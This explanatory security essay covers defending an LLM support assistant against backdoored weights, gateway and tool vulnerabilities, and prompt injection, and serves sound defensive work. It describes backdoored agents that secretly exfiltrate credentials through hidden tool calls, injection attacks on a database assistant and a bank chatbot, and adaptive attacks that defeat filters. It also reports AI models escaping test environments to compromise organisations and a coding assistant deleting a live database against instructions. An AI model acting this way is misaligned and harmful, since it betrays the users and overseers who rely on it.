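As of early December 2026, there doesn't seem to be any publicly confirmed case of an attack on a company through a backdoor in a model's weights. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* says such attacks have "already happened in the wild", but its example is PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which a model that researchers had uploaded to a public hub gave false information. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* presents another demonstration, BadSeek, which is nearly identical to a Qwen coding model. The malicious models that researchers found on Hugging Face in November used chat templates, pickle files and Python code.

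This is only moderately reassuring, because a backdoored answer can look like an ordinary mistake, which a company would probably correct without investigating. But attackers have easier methods that have been shown to work, so a small firm should review the Python files its server loads before spending weeks searching weights.

### Tests a company can do now

The firm should prefer a model from an identifiable maker, and the maker's own release over a stranger's fine-tune of it. This makes a deliberate backdoor less likely and gives the firm someone to contact if it finds a problem. The training data may still have been poisoned without the maker's knowledge.

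If the firm does want someone else's fine-tune, it can run an acceptance test that gives the same inputs to the fine-tune and the original model. For the support assistant, an engineer might use 300 old tickets and 50 requests that the model should refuse, such as a request for another customer's address. The engineer then compares the two models' refusals, the links in their answers and their requests to change tickets. Preparing the test might take two days, and repeating it an hour or two.

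The comparison should reveal missing safeguards fairly reliably. If the original refuses 48 of the 50 requests and the fine-tune refuses 12, the fine-tune lacks safeguards that the original has. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend safety regression tests of this kind for fine-tuned models and adapters. If none of the 300 tickets produces a harmful answer, the true rate of harmful answers on similar tickets is probably below 1%. The test provides almost no evidence about rare triggers, although the firm can easily add a few later dates, other languages and long conversations. If the original has a backdoor, the fine-tune may have inherited it, and the comparison could show no difference.

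**The firm should test the exact version it will deploy.** Companies often compress a model by storing each weight less precisely, which can shrink an eight-billion-parameter model from 16 gigabytes to four or five. The compressed copy has different weights, so it can give different answers. Even much smaller differences can matter. CertiK's *Weight2Shell* (2026) demonstrates a model that behaves normally on an Nvidia graphics processor but runs a system command on an Apple chip, because the two round numbers slightly differently. The acceptance test should therefore use the same compressed file, chat template, inference server and type of processor as the deployed system. The firm should repeat the test whenever one of these changes, and after any fine-tuning of its own. Passing shows that the deployed version handles the tested inputs properly, but those inputs may not include one that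 triggers hidden behaviour.

A firm that rents a hosted model can run the same acceptance test, but it can't scan the weights. It also has to repeat the test when the provider updates the model.

Since none of these tests can rule out a backdoor, the appliance firm also has to limit what the model can do. The SilentCall agents sent out credentials through an extra tool call on at least 99.6% of triggered requests and never mentioned it in their visible answers. Monitoring tool calls could catch them because the extra call was visible regardless of the trigger. The firm can similarly block any ticket change that the current customer's case doesn't justify. Blocking ticket changes won't help if the backdoor only makes the assistant give bad advice, such as telling a customer that a cracked blender jug is safe to use.

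## Reviewing the whole architecture

Before the appliance firm can block an unjustified ticket change, it has to know which account makes the change and what else that account can access. In an architecture review, reviewers find this out by tracing data through the running application and recording who can access what. Reviewing a system the size of the support assistant takes two people about two days, and one of them should not have helped build it.

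The review should cover all the parts together, because developers often fix a flaw in one part by changing another. Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in 753 developer posts about security problems in AI projects, which they sorted into 32 kinds of issue. Many of the AI-specific problems came from complicated dependencies and data flows.

### Draw the data flows and mark the trust boundaries

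Reviewers start by listing the programs running on each machine, the network connections those programs hold open and every service on the cloud bill. They then draw a diagram with an arrow for each flow of data. They open the original design only after finishing this diagram, and compare the two. The flows people forget usually go to backups, analytics and error-reporting services, which may receive whole customer conversations.

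Next they mark the trust boundaries. For the support assistant, the result might look like this:

| Boundary | What crosses it | Who may have shaped it | What the firm should check there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website to application | A customer's message | Anyone | Who the customer is, and how many messages they send |
| Document index to application | Manuals, policies, old tickets | Staff, suppliers, earlier customers | Whether this customer may see each passage |
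| Application to gateway | The combined text and a virtual key | Everyone above | Whether the key belongs to this application |
| Gateway to application | The model's answer and any requested ticket change | Everyone above, the model's publisher, an intruder in the gateway | Whether the customer could have asked for this change directly |
| Application to ticket system | The change itself | Everyone above | Whether the account may edit this ticket in this way |

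The fourth boundary is the easiest for developers to overlook, because the model's answer comes from the firm's own server and feels like internal data. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. The application should therefore treat a request from the model as it would one typed by the customer.

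### List every credential and what it opens

For each password, key and token, the reviewers record where the firm stores it, which program uses it, when it expires and everything it gives access to. They should determine that access from the permission settings of the system that accepts the credential, because an account's name may not match its permissions. An account called `ticket-reader` may have gained write access two years ago.

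The search should include the model's standing instructions. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang advise treating these instructions as configuration that outsiders may recover, not as secure storage. If a developer has put a database password there, the firm should replace that password.

The gateway needs the closest review because it holds so many keys. In April 2026 LiteLLM fixed a flaw, CVE-2026-42208, in the code that checks whether a caller's key is valid. Affected versions inserted the caller's text directly into a database query, so an attacker could send database commands in place of a key (SQL injection). According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-42208* (2026), the attack required no login and let an attacker read the gateway's database, possibly modify it, and reach the credentials it manages.

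The fix came out on 19 April. The first recorded attack came at 16:17 UTC on 26 April, about 26 hours after the advisory appeared in GitHub's global database (The Hacker News, 2026). Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack, reports a gap of 36 hours from disclosure (Clark, 2026, *CVE-2026-42208*). The two sources probably measure from different moments. The attacker targeted the table of stored provider credentials, so they knew what a gateway holds. On 8 May the US cyber security agency CISA added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities, with a deadline of 11 May, according to the record at NIST, the US standards agency.

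A careful company that had responded to the March malware by staying on LiteLLM 1.82.6, the newest release the project had checked at the time, was still running a vulnerable version. A strict seven-day wait before installing new releases would have delayed the fix until 26 April, the day the attack began. An exception for published security fixes would have allowed it a day or two earlier.

LiteLLM says the practical effect depended on network exposure, database permissions and what the database stored. An architecture review examines all three. If the appliance firm's gateway had accepted connections only from the firm's own application, a stranger couldn't have sent it the malicious key.

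### Find what is reachable from the internet

An engineer can scan the firm's public addresses from a phone's internet connection and compare the results with the drawing. For the support assistant, only the website should respond. The check takes an afternoon, and the firm can automate it afterwards.

Such scans often find inference servers. Ollama, a popular program for running models locally, has no login and by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on. A developer who changes one setting so that a colleague can use the model may open it to everyone. In September 2025 Cisco's Talos research team found about 1,100 exposed Ollama servers, roughly a fifth of them with models that anyone could use. In January 2026 SentinelLABS and Censys reported about 175,000 in 130 countries.

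Most of that difference probably comes from the method. Talos searched an existing index of internet-connected devices, while the larger count includes every machine seen, even briefly, over 293 days. Many of those machines were on home connections, so the count doesn't measure company practice. Nearly half of the machines offered models that can call tools, although this doesn't show that anyone had connected a tool.

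Adding a login to the main address may not be enough, because a server can open other network ports. The inference server vLLM did this when used with Mooncake, an add-on that moves data between machines that share the work of running a model. It opened extra ports to every network the machine was on and used pickle to load whatever arrived there, so anyone who could reach a port could run code (CVE-2025-32444). Milvus, a database often used as a document index, had a different fault that let a caller skip the login and become an administrator by setting one internal header in a request (CVE-2025-64513).

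Reviewers should assume that strangers know every address in the architecture diagram, because a hard-to-guess address gives little protection. Tom's Hardware describes how outsiders reached Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had restricted, by guessing its online location from naming patterns. The patterns were exposed when attackers broke into Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, through LiteLLM.

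### Check whose permissions each search and tool call uses

An assistant can look up a customer's order with the customer's permissions or with its own. The appliance firm's assistant uses its own account, which can edit every ticket, so only the model's choice of ticket number keeps one customer out of another's records. Security engineers call a program like this a confused deputy, because someone with fewer permissions can trick it into using its broader ones for them.

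The firm can fix this without changing the model:

1. The customer logs in, and the application asks the ticket system for a token that covers only that customer's tickets.
2. The model reads the conversation and requests "send replacement" for ticket 4471.
3. The application checks that 4471 belongs to this customer and that a replacement is one of the few actions it permits.
4. It makes the change with the customer's token, which the ticket system would reject for anyone else's ticket.

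If someone tricks the model into naming ticket 4472, the request fails at step 3. If that check has a bug, the request fails at step 4. Building this might take a week, mostly because some ticket systems don't issue tokens for individual customers. With those systems, the firm has to rely on its own check and test it more heavily.

In 2025 the security company General Analysis showed how an overly broad key can expose secrets. Its researchers put instructions in a support ticket stored in a Supabase database. A developer's coding assistant, whose key bypassed the database's access rules, read the ticket and copied secret tokens into a reply the attacker could see. A key subject to those rules would have prevented the assistant from reading the tokens, and a read-only key would have prevented it from posting them.

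Before any passage reaches the model, the search index should likewise filter out documents the customer isn't allowed to see. Telling the model not to reveal those passages is much weaker protection, because the text is already in its context.

Many companies connect tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024 for linking AI assistants to other systems. Matthews (2026) reports in *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* that the security company Alt Security found dozens of flaws in software built on MCP. In controlled experiments, its researchers also got past security checks in software from Amazon Web Services. Fixes existed for the five flaws Alt Security had made public, but many it had reported privately were still unpatched in late November. Vulnerability scanners will miss these unpublished flaws,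 so a company has to limit what each MCP server can reach and remove any server it doesn't use.

Programs that connect to MCP servers can have flaws too. The security company JFrog found that a malicious server could run commands on the user's machine through `mcp-remote`, a small program that links an assistant to a remote MCP server. Orchestration frameworks, the libraries that string together prompts, searches and tool calls, can also have flaws. The widely used LangChain framework labels its own saved objects with the key `lc`, but until December 2025 it didn't distinguish that label from the same key in ordinary data. An attacker who got the model to produce text in this form could choose an object for LangChain to rebuild when it reloaded the data. Under some settings, this exposed secrets such as model API keys.

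| Part | Typical fault | Case | Affected versions | Fixed in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Holds many keys and accepts strangers' requests | LiteLLM, CVE-2026-42208 | 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 | 1.83.7 |
| Inference server | Listens on networks it doesn't need | vLLM with Mooncake, CVE-2025-32444 | 0.6.5 to 0.8.4 | 0.8.5 |
| Document store | Has no login, or one that callers can skip | Milvus, CVE-2025-64513 | Before 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 | 2.4.24, 2.5.21 and 2.6.5 |
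| Tool connection | Trusts whatever it connects to | `mcp-remote`, CVE-2025-6514 | 0.0.5 to 0.1.15 | 0.1.16 |
| Orchestration framework | Treats the model's output as its own data | `langchain-core`, CVE-2025-68664 | Before 0.3.81, and 1.0.0 to 1.2.4 | 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 |

These minimum versions fix only the flaws listed, and later advisories may require newer ones. A private network would have kept outsiders from reaching the first three flaws even before fixes existed. It protects much less against the last two, where the harmful data arrives through a connection the company allowed on purpose.

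### Check the separation between customers

Data can leak between customers without an attack. In June 2025 Asana, which makes work management software, found a bug in its new MCP server that could show one organisation's data to users at another. The bug affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana took the server offline for more than a week.

The appliance firm can create two test customers, put an unusual phrase in one customer's ticket, and use the other's account to ask the assistant for it. An engineer should try several wordings and also test the conversation history, any long-term memory and the gateway's cache. Some gateways save answers and reuse them for similar questions, so "Where is my order?" could return someone else's delivery address. The test takes about two hours. A pass is only moderately reassuring, because a leak may happen only when the system is busy or two customers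 share a name.

Old tickets are the hardest case because they contain useful solutions alongside names and addresses. Staff could write up the fifty most common problems without personal details and index those write-ups instead of the tickets. The assistant then can't leak private details from the tickets, but someone has to keep the write-ups current.

### Check outbound connections, spending limits and logs

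Every machine, not only the inference server, should have a short list of places it may contact. The application, for example, needs to contact the gateway, the index and the ticket system. An engineer can test each machine's list by trying to reach an outside website from that machine.

Data can still be sent out through a permitted site if the site accepts uploads. The credential stealer in the fake Llama model used Hugging Face this way. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had left test environments and compromised real organisations. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler describes one in which a model published a package on PyPI, and 15 systems the model had never contacted then downloaded it. One of these systems belonged to a security company whose scanner routinely installs packages to check them for malware. The scanner ran the package's code, which sent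 out the company's credentials. An outbound rule that allows PyPI should therefore permit only downloads.

Attackers can also run up a company's bill, which Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call denial of wallet. If a company rents a hosted model at two cents per message, its usual 1,000 messages a day cost $20, but a script sending 100 messages a second would cost about $170,000 a day. A hard limit of $60 a day in the gateway prevents that, but the script would use up the budget in 30 seconds and shut the assistant down for everyone. The company also needs a limit per customer, and a lower one for visitors who haven't logged in.

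For each tool call, the log should record the customer, the requested action, the account that carried it out and whether the application allowed it. The services should be able to add entries but not delete them. Many companies collect logs that nobody reads. According to The Record, none of the organisations affected by the three July incidents had noticed the activity themselves. The firm can test its monitoring by having an engineer request another customer's ticket twenty times and checking whether anyone follows up.

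### What a compromised gateway can reach

Suppose an attacker can run commands on the appliance firm's gateway, as the malicious LiteLLM releases allowed, and keeps that access for six hours. The firm has 60,000 customers on record and handles 1,000 conversations a day, spread evenly over the day.

In the original design, all services log in with one account, `assistant-prod`. Its key never expires, and every machine has a copy. In the new design, each service has its own account with a credential that expires after 15 minutes. The gateway's account can only call the inference server and add log entries.

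| System | One shared account | Separate accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations passing through the gateway | Read and alter | Read and alter |
| Inference server | Send requests, change settings, replace files | Send requests |
| Document index | Read, change and delete everything | No direct access |
| Ticket system and order history | Read and edit the records of all 60,000 customers | No direct access |
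| Model registry | Replace the model and its list of hashes | No access |
| Backups | Copy or delete | No access |
| Logs | Read and delete | Add entries |

In the new design, the gateway sits between the model and the application, so the attacker can still rewrite the model's answers, insert a link to a fake payment page, or forge a request to change a ticket. But the application checks each request against the logged-in customer, so the attacker can affect only people who are using the assistant at the time. In six hours, that would be about 250 conversations (1,000 × 6/24).

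Expiry doesn't help much while the attacker remains on the machine, because the gateway keeps receiving new credentials and the attacker can copy each one. Once the firm has rebuilt the machine, any stolen copy stops working within 15 minutes, even if nobody revokes it. The key that LiteLLM forgot to revoke still worked more than four months after it became public. A shared key is also harder to revoke, because revoking it takes every service offline at once, so staff may hesitate for hours.

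Separate accounts don't protect what the gateway stores. If its database holds 90 days of full conversations, the attacker can read 90,000 of them in either design. The firm should store less in it, perhaps only the time, cost and customer number of each request.

Setting up the separate accounts might take a small firm three to five days. To check the work, an engineer logs in to the gateway's machine and tries to open a ticket, search the index, change a file in the registry and delete a log entry. The engineer should also request the ticket account's token from the service that issues credentials. If the service returns the token, the accounts are not effectively separate.

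### The intrusion into Anthropic's business systems

Attackers can bypass the LLM application and enter through ordinary office software. In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had entered internal systems at Anthropic, which pays outside researchers to find vulnerabilities. According to Cathedral's draft report, summarised by Yildirim (2026) in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, the agents exploited flaws in third-party business software and took less than 12 hours to find paths to meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages.

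Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a limited set of sales, human resources and IT systems that contained business contact details and some basic user account records. It said they hadn't reached customers' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights.

The two companies disagree about how long the intrusion took. Logan Graham, who leads Anthropic's cyber security work, said it took "several days", according to *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security* (Wright, 2026). But Anthropic also said that Cathedral had first spent several days attacking Anthropic's own software without success. Both figures could be right if Cathedral is counting only the time its agents needed once they turned to the third-party tools.

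Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about whether Cathedral followed the rules. Graham called the approach out of scope because it relied on several flaws in other companies' products. Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing all its activity and of exaggerating the national security implications. Cathedral replied that it had kept its data access to the minimum, as good research practice requires. Each side has a commercial reason for its version, since Cathedral sells security tools and Anthropic's customers trust it with their data. Chowdhary (2026) notes in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* that nobody had named the suppliers or the flaws, so outsiders can't judge how difficult the attack was.

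Anthropic says its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic disabled the affected software until its suppliers had confirmed fixes. It also cites Alex Stamos, the security chief at the AI company Cognition, who reviewed Cathedral's report for the *Washington Post* and considered the findings significant. Stamos said that connecting outside applications to company systems is difficult everywhere, but that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

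If Anthropic's account is right, the separation between its office systems and its models held. This is fairly weak evidence that no path connects them, because researchers who deliberately limit their access may stop before they find one.

The appliance firm has the same kind of exposure. Its ticket system may have a dozen connected applications, including a survey tool that someone tried for a month in 2024 and can still read every ticket. The system's settings page usually lists these applications and their permissions. Removing the unused applications and narrowing the permissions of the rest takes about half a day, and it protects the same customer records as the work on the assistant's own account.

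### How a review goes wrong

A deployed system can differ from its architecture diagram. The Record reports that Anthropic's July incidents began when a misunderstanding with Irregular, a company that ran evaluations for Anthropic, left the machines running Claude open to the internet. A reviewer who read only a plan for isolated test machines would have approved it, but logging in to one of the machines and trying to open a website would have revealed the problem in a minute.

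Some AI systems never get onto the diagram. The law firm Alston & Bird reports from IBM's 2026 survey that 68% of organisations with a breach had no policies to oversee AI use or manage shadow AI (AI tools that staff use without approval). Incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled in a year. The 68% figure suggests that many companies couldn't list all their AI tools, though it doesn't show that missing policies cause breaches. The appliance firm can look for unapproved tools in expense claims, cloud bills and network logs that show connections to model providers. Staff will probably reveal more if the firm promises to approve or replace their tools and not to punish anyone.

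Components can also arrive inside a product the company bought. CIRCL's *CVE-2026-42208 (GCVE-0-2026-42208)*, a public record of the LiteLLM flaw, lists several Red Hat products, including OpenShift AI. A listing doesn't prove a product is vulnerable, but a company that never installed LiteLLM itself would still need to ask its suppliers whether their products contain it.

**Permissions also grow after approval.** Suppose the firm lets the assistant issue refunds of up to £200 during the January sales because the support team is overwhelmed. In June the assistant still has that permission, and last autumn's architecture drawing doesn't show it. LiteLLM relaxed its release approval rule for convenience, and an attacker exploited the change the same week. A temporary permission should have an end date that the system enforces. A script can also compare every account's actual permissions with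 the approved list once a month, and an engineer can read the results in perhaps ten minutes.

### When to review again

The appliance firm doesn't need to repeat the full two-day review after each change. It can usually redraw the affected arrows and rerun their tests in an hour or two. It should do so when:

- the assistant gains a tool, or a new action in an existing tool;
- the index gains a source of documents, especially one that outsiders can write to;
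- an account gains a permission, or a credential moves to another machine;
- the firm changes its gateway, inference server or framework, or switches between its own model and a hosted one;
- a service becomes reachable from the internet or gets a new outbound destination;
- a new group of people starts using the assistant;
- a supplier reports a breach, or attackers start exploiting a flaw in one of the components.

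The index is probably the easiest of these to miss. An employee may connect a shared mailbox to it so that the assistant can find warranty letters, without changing any code or permissions. Anyone who knows the mailbox's address can then send text to the model by email.

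## Whether prompt injection should come last

An email to that shared mailbox could carry a prompt injection, and no package audit or model scan would stop it. One view is that a company should still leave prompt injection until last, and first audit its packages and models and review its architecture. The argument has three premises:

1. Malicious code in a package or model acts before any prompt filter runs.
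2. Package and file checks have clearer pass conditions than defences against injected text.
3. The architecture decides how much damage a successful injection can do.

All three are largely true, but they justify postponing only some defences. Those that try to make prompt injection less likely to succeed, through filters, warnings in the model's instructions or extra training, can usually wait. Defences that limit what the model can do after a successful injection are part of the architecture, and for some systems they should come first.

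### What practitioners advise

Few practitioners seem to recommend exactly that order, but several security testers come close. Van Tuyl (2026), in *AI Red Teaming Still Comes Back to Identity, Access, and Attack Paths*, reports finding mostly old mistakes in new forms, and advises companies to "start with the fundamentals and apply them more aggressively, not less". Van Tuyl lists accounts, permissions and the paths between systems as fundamentals, but not packages.

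NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents* draws on six months of attacks by the company's own testers and lists eight controls in rough order of importance. Restricting who can use the agent comes first, installing packages only from validated sources comes fifth, and using a recent model comes last. So NVIDIA agrees that architecture should come before making the model harder to fool, but it also puts most architectural controls before packages. Testers who attack a running agent will rarely come across a hijacked package, so lists like these may rank supply chain security too low.

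The blogger chasepd argues in *Prompt injection is overrated* that most harmful cases are "a traditional security vulnerability masquerading as a prompt injection issue". If a car dealer's assistant agrees to sell a car for $1, the fault is in the purchasing system, which accepts whatever price the model sends. chasepd makes an exception for AI browsers and for agents that have broad powers and work where the user can't see them.

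On the other side, Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) summarises an OWASP report that links prompt injection to six of its ten risk categories for agents. That count doesn't show how many failures injection caused, so it can't support the headline by itself.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, makes a better case for starting early. The author thinks companies may never be able to eliminate prompt injection, so developers need to know about it before they design anything. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, David C writes, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A company that leaves the subject until after the architecture review would reach that conclusion too late.

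### What the OWASP ranking measures

OWASP's 2025 list for LLM applications ranks prompt injection first and supply chain third, based on practitioners' judgment of which risks were most critical. The ranking doesn't measure how often each problem occurs or what it costs to fix, and it isn't an order in which to tackle them, so it doesn't necessarily contradict the advice to leave prompt injection until last.

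For the 2026 list, OWASP also checked that judgment against 6,639 recorded incidents. The vote counted for three-quarters of the result and the incidents for one-quarter, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). Prompt injection stayed first, and supply chain fell to fourth because excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

Prompt injection would have ranked twelfth by incidents alone. RockCyber's *Two witnesses disagree about prompt injection* (2026) reports that the vote came from a survey of about 29 practitioners. OWASP (2026) credits hundreds of experts with developing the list, so most of them presumably contributed in other ways. Cohen's kappa between the vote and the incidents was 0.20, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 90% confidence interval runs from −0.16 to 0.57, so the two rankings might agree moderately or no better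 than chance.

OWASP, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, explains the low incident count by saying that teams "fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. RockCyber points out that vulnerability databases record flaws in particular product versions, whereas an injection often has no affected version or patch. RockCyber's explanation is more convincing because it follows from how the databases work, while OWASP's would need evidence of attacks that the defences had stopped. The databases' bias towards flaws in specific versions probably also inflates the count of supply chain problems, as in the GitHub advisories that Shifat and colleagues sorted.

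Attempts at injection are common. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined about 1.09 million suspicious web pages that a deployed browser agent had read over roughly a year. A panel of three AI models classified 58,036 of them as containing an instruction meant to divert an agent from its task. Some of these instructions were fairly mild, such as attempts to change an agent's preferences, and the count doesn't measure how many worked.

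RockCyber suggests spending first where the vote and the incidents agree. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity, quoted by the OWASP GenAI Security Project, says the two agree most clearly on excessive agency. Invicti also mentions sensitive information disclosure, which ranks second. Both problems depend heavily on what the application can access, which is a reason to start with architecture before packages and filters.

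### Malicious code runs before any filter

The malware in LiteLLM release 1.82.8 ran whenever Python started. A prompt filter written in Python on the same machine would have started after the malware, which could have switched it off. SC Media says a model may likewise have been "compromised before a single prompt is entered".

This shows that a filter can't replace a package audit, but it doesn't show which is more urgent. Prompt injection doesn't require a compromised supplier. The malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026 were available for only a few hours, while anyone can send the appliance firm's assistant a message at any time. But one bad package can steal every credential on a machine, while an injected message can use only what the assistant can reach. Packages are therefore the bigger danger if the assistant can reach very little, but may not be if it can make payments.

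A firm that uses a hosted model has no model files to audit, so it can skip most of that step, but it still has packages and an architecture to secure.

Injection can also undo a package audit. NVIDIA's testers found that coding agents would readily install a malicious package when asked, because installing packages is a normal part of their work. An agent that can install software from anywhere can add an unaudited package after the audit. Restricting it to an internal mirror of approved packages prevents this.

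### Package checks are easier to pass or fail

An engineer can finish checking package hashes against the lock file, and an auditor can confirm the result in minutes, because each hash either matches or doesn't. Prompt injection is harder to test because the same text may fail five times and then succeed, so Van Tuyl advises repeating each attack and recording the conditions.

Even chasepd, who thinks the threat is overrated, compares a model that resists 99.9% of attempts to a login page that accepts one wrong password in a thousand. If the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 1,000 of them has about a 63% chance (1 − 0.999^1000) of succeeding at least once. A company that saw all 100 of its test injections fail would have learned little about its chances against that attacker.

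But a clear pass condition doesn't make a check more important. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed, but the file may have been malicious from the start. Some defences against injection also have clear pass conditions. For example, the ticket system either refuses one customer's request for another customer's ticket or it doesn't, however persuasive the injected text is. The premise therefore applies to defences that rely on the model's judgment, and much less to limits that ordinary code enforces.

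### How filters and trained resistance perform

Many defences seem effective but fail once the attacker can adapt to them. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) reports that fixed attacks had stopped working on the newest models by mid-2025. Nasr and colleagues (2025) then let an automated attacker revise its text after each failure, and its success rate against twelve published defences rose from almost zero to over 90%.

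Models have improved since then. Attacks that people devised in GraySwan Arena, a public contest, succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. To test whether this meant the problem was solved, Kurakin and colleagues at Google DeepMind built 100 scenarios in which an agent did one task, such as booking a tutor, while an attacker tried to make it do something unrelated, such as recording a health measurement. The attacker, a group of AI agents that shared notes, could reliably divert models that had seemed robust, and every model was less resistant to more capable attackers.

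The attacker's goals were harmless, which gave the models less reason to refuse than a theft would have. The researchers also switched off the safeguards Google places around its Gemini models. The results therefore probably overstate the danger in a finished product, but they are good evidence that a model's own resistance isn't enough. The open-weight models Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-4.1-Flash resisted particularly poorly. The appliance firm's open-weight model may well be easier to fool than a leading hosted one, so the limits around it matter more.

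Two studies of web agents found a similar gap between fixed and adapted attacks. Chen and colleagues started with injections from real websites and revised them using each agent's responses. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tested added defences, including SnapGuard, DeAction and ICD, against attacks that appear on the screen.

| What resisted the attack | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adapted attacks |
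|---|---|---|
| Twelve published defences (Nasr and colleagues) | Almost 0% | Over 90% |
| Browser agents (Chen and colleagues) | A few percent | 79% on average, up to 95% |
| SnapGuard, on two web agents | 16% and 24% | 81% and 78% |
| DeAction, on the same two agents | 70% and 61% | 74% and 88% |
| ICD, on one of the two | 37% | 70% |

DeAction compares each action the agent proposes with the user's task. It did best on pages that ask the agent to grant a permission, where 43% of attacks still succeeded. Granting a permission is easier to recognise as suspicious than typing in a box, but 43% is far too high for an agent that handles money.

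A company that tests its own system can easily get a false pass. Kurakin and colleagues found only one openly available adaptive attacker, Siren, and it had a very low success rate even against the previous generation of models. If all of Siren's attacks fail against a company's system, the result mostly reflects Siren's weakness and is little evidence that the system is secure.

Filters also block harmless text, which makes the application less useful. Chen and colleagues tested detectors on pairs of web pages that were identical except for the injection. On HTML pages, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3% of the injections and flagged 14% of the clean pages, while Claude Opus 5.5 missed about a fifth of the injections and flagged 4% of the clean pages. A small detector that the researchers had trained on the same kind of pages missed about 2% of the injections and flagged 1.4% of the clean pages,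 but its false alarm rate rose to 7.4% when the pages were in Markdown, a simpler text format.

If detectors flagged harmless customer messages at the same rate as harmless web pages, the best detector would flag about 14 of the appliance firm's 1,000 messages a day, which staff could review, and GPT-6 Astra would flag about 143. These detection rates are for injections as the researchers found them, so an attacker who can keep testing the detector would probably get past it more often.

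### What limits on data and permissions achieve

Controls in ordinary code have done better in tests, though researchers haven't attacked them as hard. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an attacker that adapted over hundreds of rounds and made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine setups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. When application code checked each answer before the user saw it, none of 15,000 attacks extracted a secret. However, it is much easier for a program to recognise a known password than bad advice about a cracked blender jug.

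The defence Progent restricts an agent's permissions from outside the model. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), standard attacks succeeded against it 4.2% of the time. In the most vulnerable application, a simulated Slack workspace, Progent reduced their success rate from 58% to 10.8%.

An attack written specifically to defeat Progent succeeded only 2.6% of the time, less often than the standard attack. This suggests that the special attack was weak, because an attacker who knows about a defence can always fall back on the standard attack. *RATION* (2026), which tests another access-control system, had the same result with a handwritten attack. It also used automated attackers that could try up to 200 times per task, which is a much better test.

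Restrictions also make an agent less useful. CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), works out the agent's steps from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, so the text can't add steps. It completed 77% of the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence. The loss is probably larger when the next step depends on what the agent reads, as in "do whatever this email asks". AgentDojo's tasks are also fairly simple, so a company should measure the loss on its own work.

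Two simpler rules can guide a design before anyone builds it. David C recommends that a model reading text from someone should have no more privileges than that person, an idea from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. For the appliance firm, this means using the customer's own token to edit tickets. Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", as Help Net Security describes it, an agent needs human approval if it can see private data, reads text from outsiders, and can send information out. It may have any two of these properties without supervision.

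**The architecture can also determine whether an injection works.** *5 lessons from red teaming AI applications* (Daniels and Muneer, 2026) describes a test of a bank's chatbot before its launch. Because the application accepted the conversation history from the customer's browser, the testers were able to insert false instructions that seemed to come from the bank and make unauthorised changes to accounts. The application can prevent this, however the false instructions are worded, by verifying the history with a cryptographic signature. The testers also found an ordinary database flaw, which no prompt filter would have fixed, that let them take control of the database server.

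Limits don't prevent every kind of harm. The support assistant can still give a customer dangerous advice without editing any ticket. A limit can also be faulty. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the code editor Cursor that let attackers misuse commands on its approved list, which ran without confirmation. Limits also help when there is no attacker. In 2025 a coding assistant at Replit deleted a live database despite instructions to change nothing, and narrower permissions could have prevented that.

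### An order of work for three systems

For an application that isn't live yet, the company should finish all the essential work before launch, so the order matters less. These orders are for a small firm with limited time:

| System | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal summariser on a hosted model | Packages and keys | Access to documents, and how summaries are displayed | Acceptance test of the hosted model | Injection filter, if any |
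| Support assistant | Quick package, model and network fixes | Permissions for ticket changes | Full model audit and separate accounts | Injection filter and repeated attack tests |
| Agent with email and payment access | Which actions the agent may take alone | Separation of reading from paying | Packages and credentials | Injection detector and repeated attack tests |

**The internal summariser** comes closest to the original advice. An employee selects a document, the hosted model summarises it, and the employee reads the result. The summariser has no tools, so an injection can distort a summary but can't change records. A job applicant could hide instructions in a CV to get a favourable summary, so the company shouldn't choose whom to interview from summaries alone. A malicious package could do far more damage by stealing the provider key and any other credentials on the machine.

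The company should therefore start by using a lock file, waiting before it installs new releases, and removing unnecessary secrets from the machine. Next it should check that employees can summarise only documents they are allowed to open, and display each summary as plain text. Some programs automatically load outside images or links in a model's answer, which Invicti notes can leak data. Plain text prevents this, so the company may never need an injection filter. The order changes if someone later lets the summariser search the web or send email.

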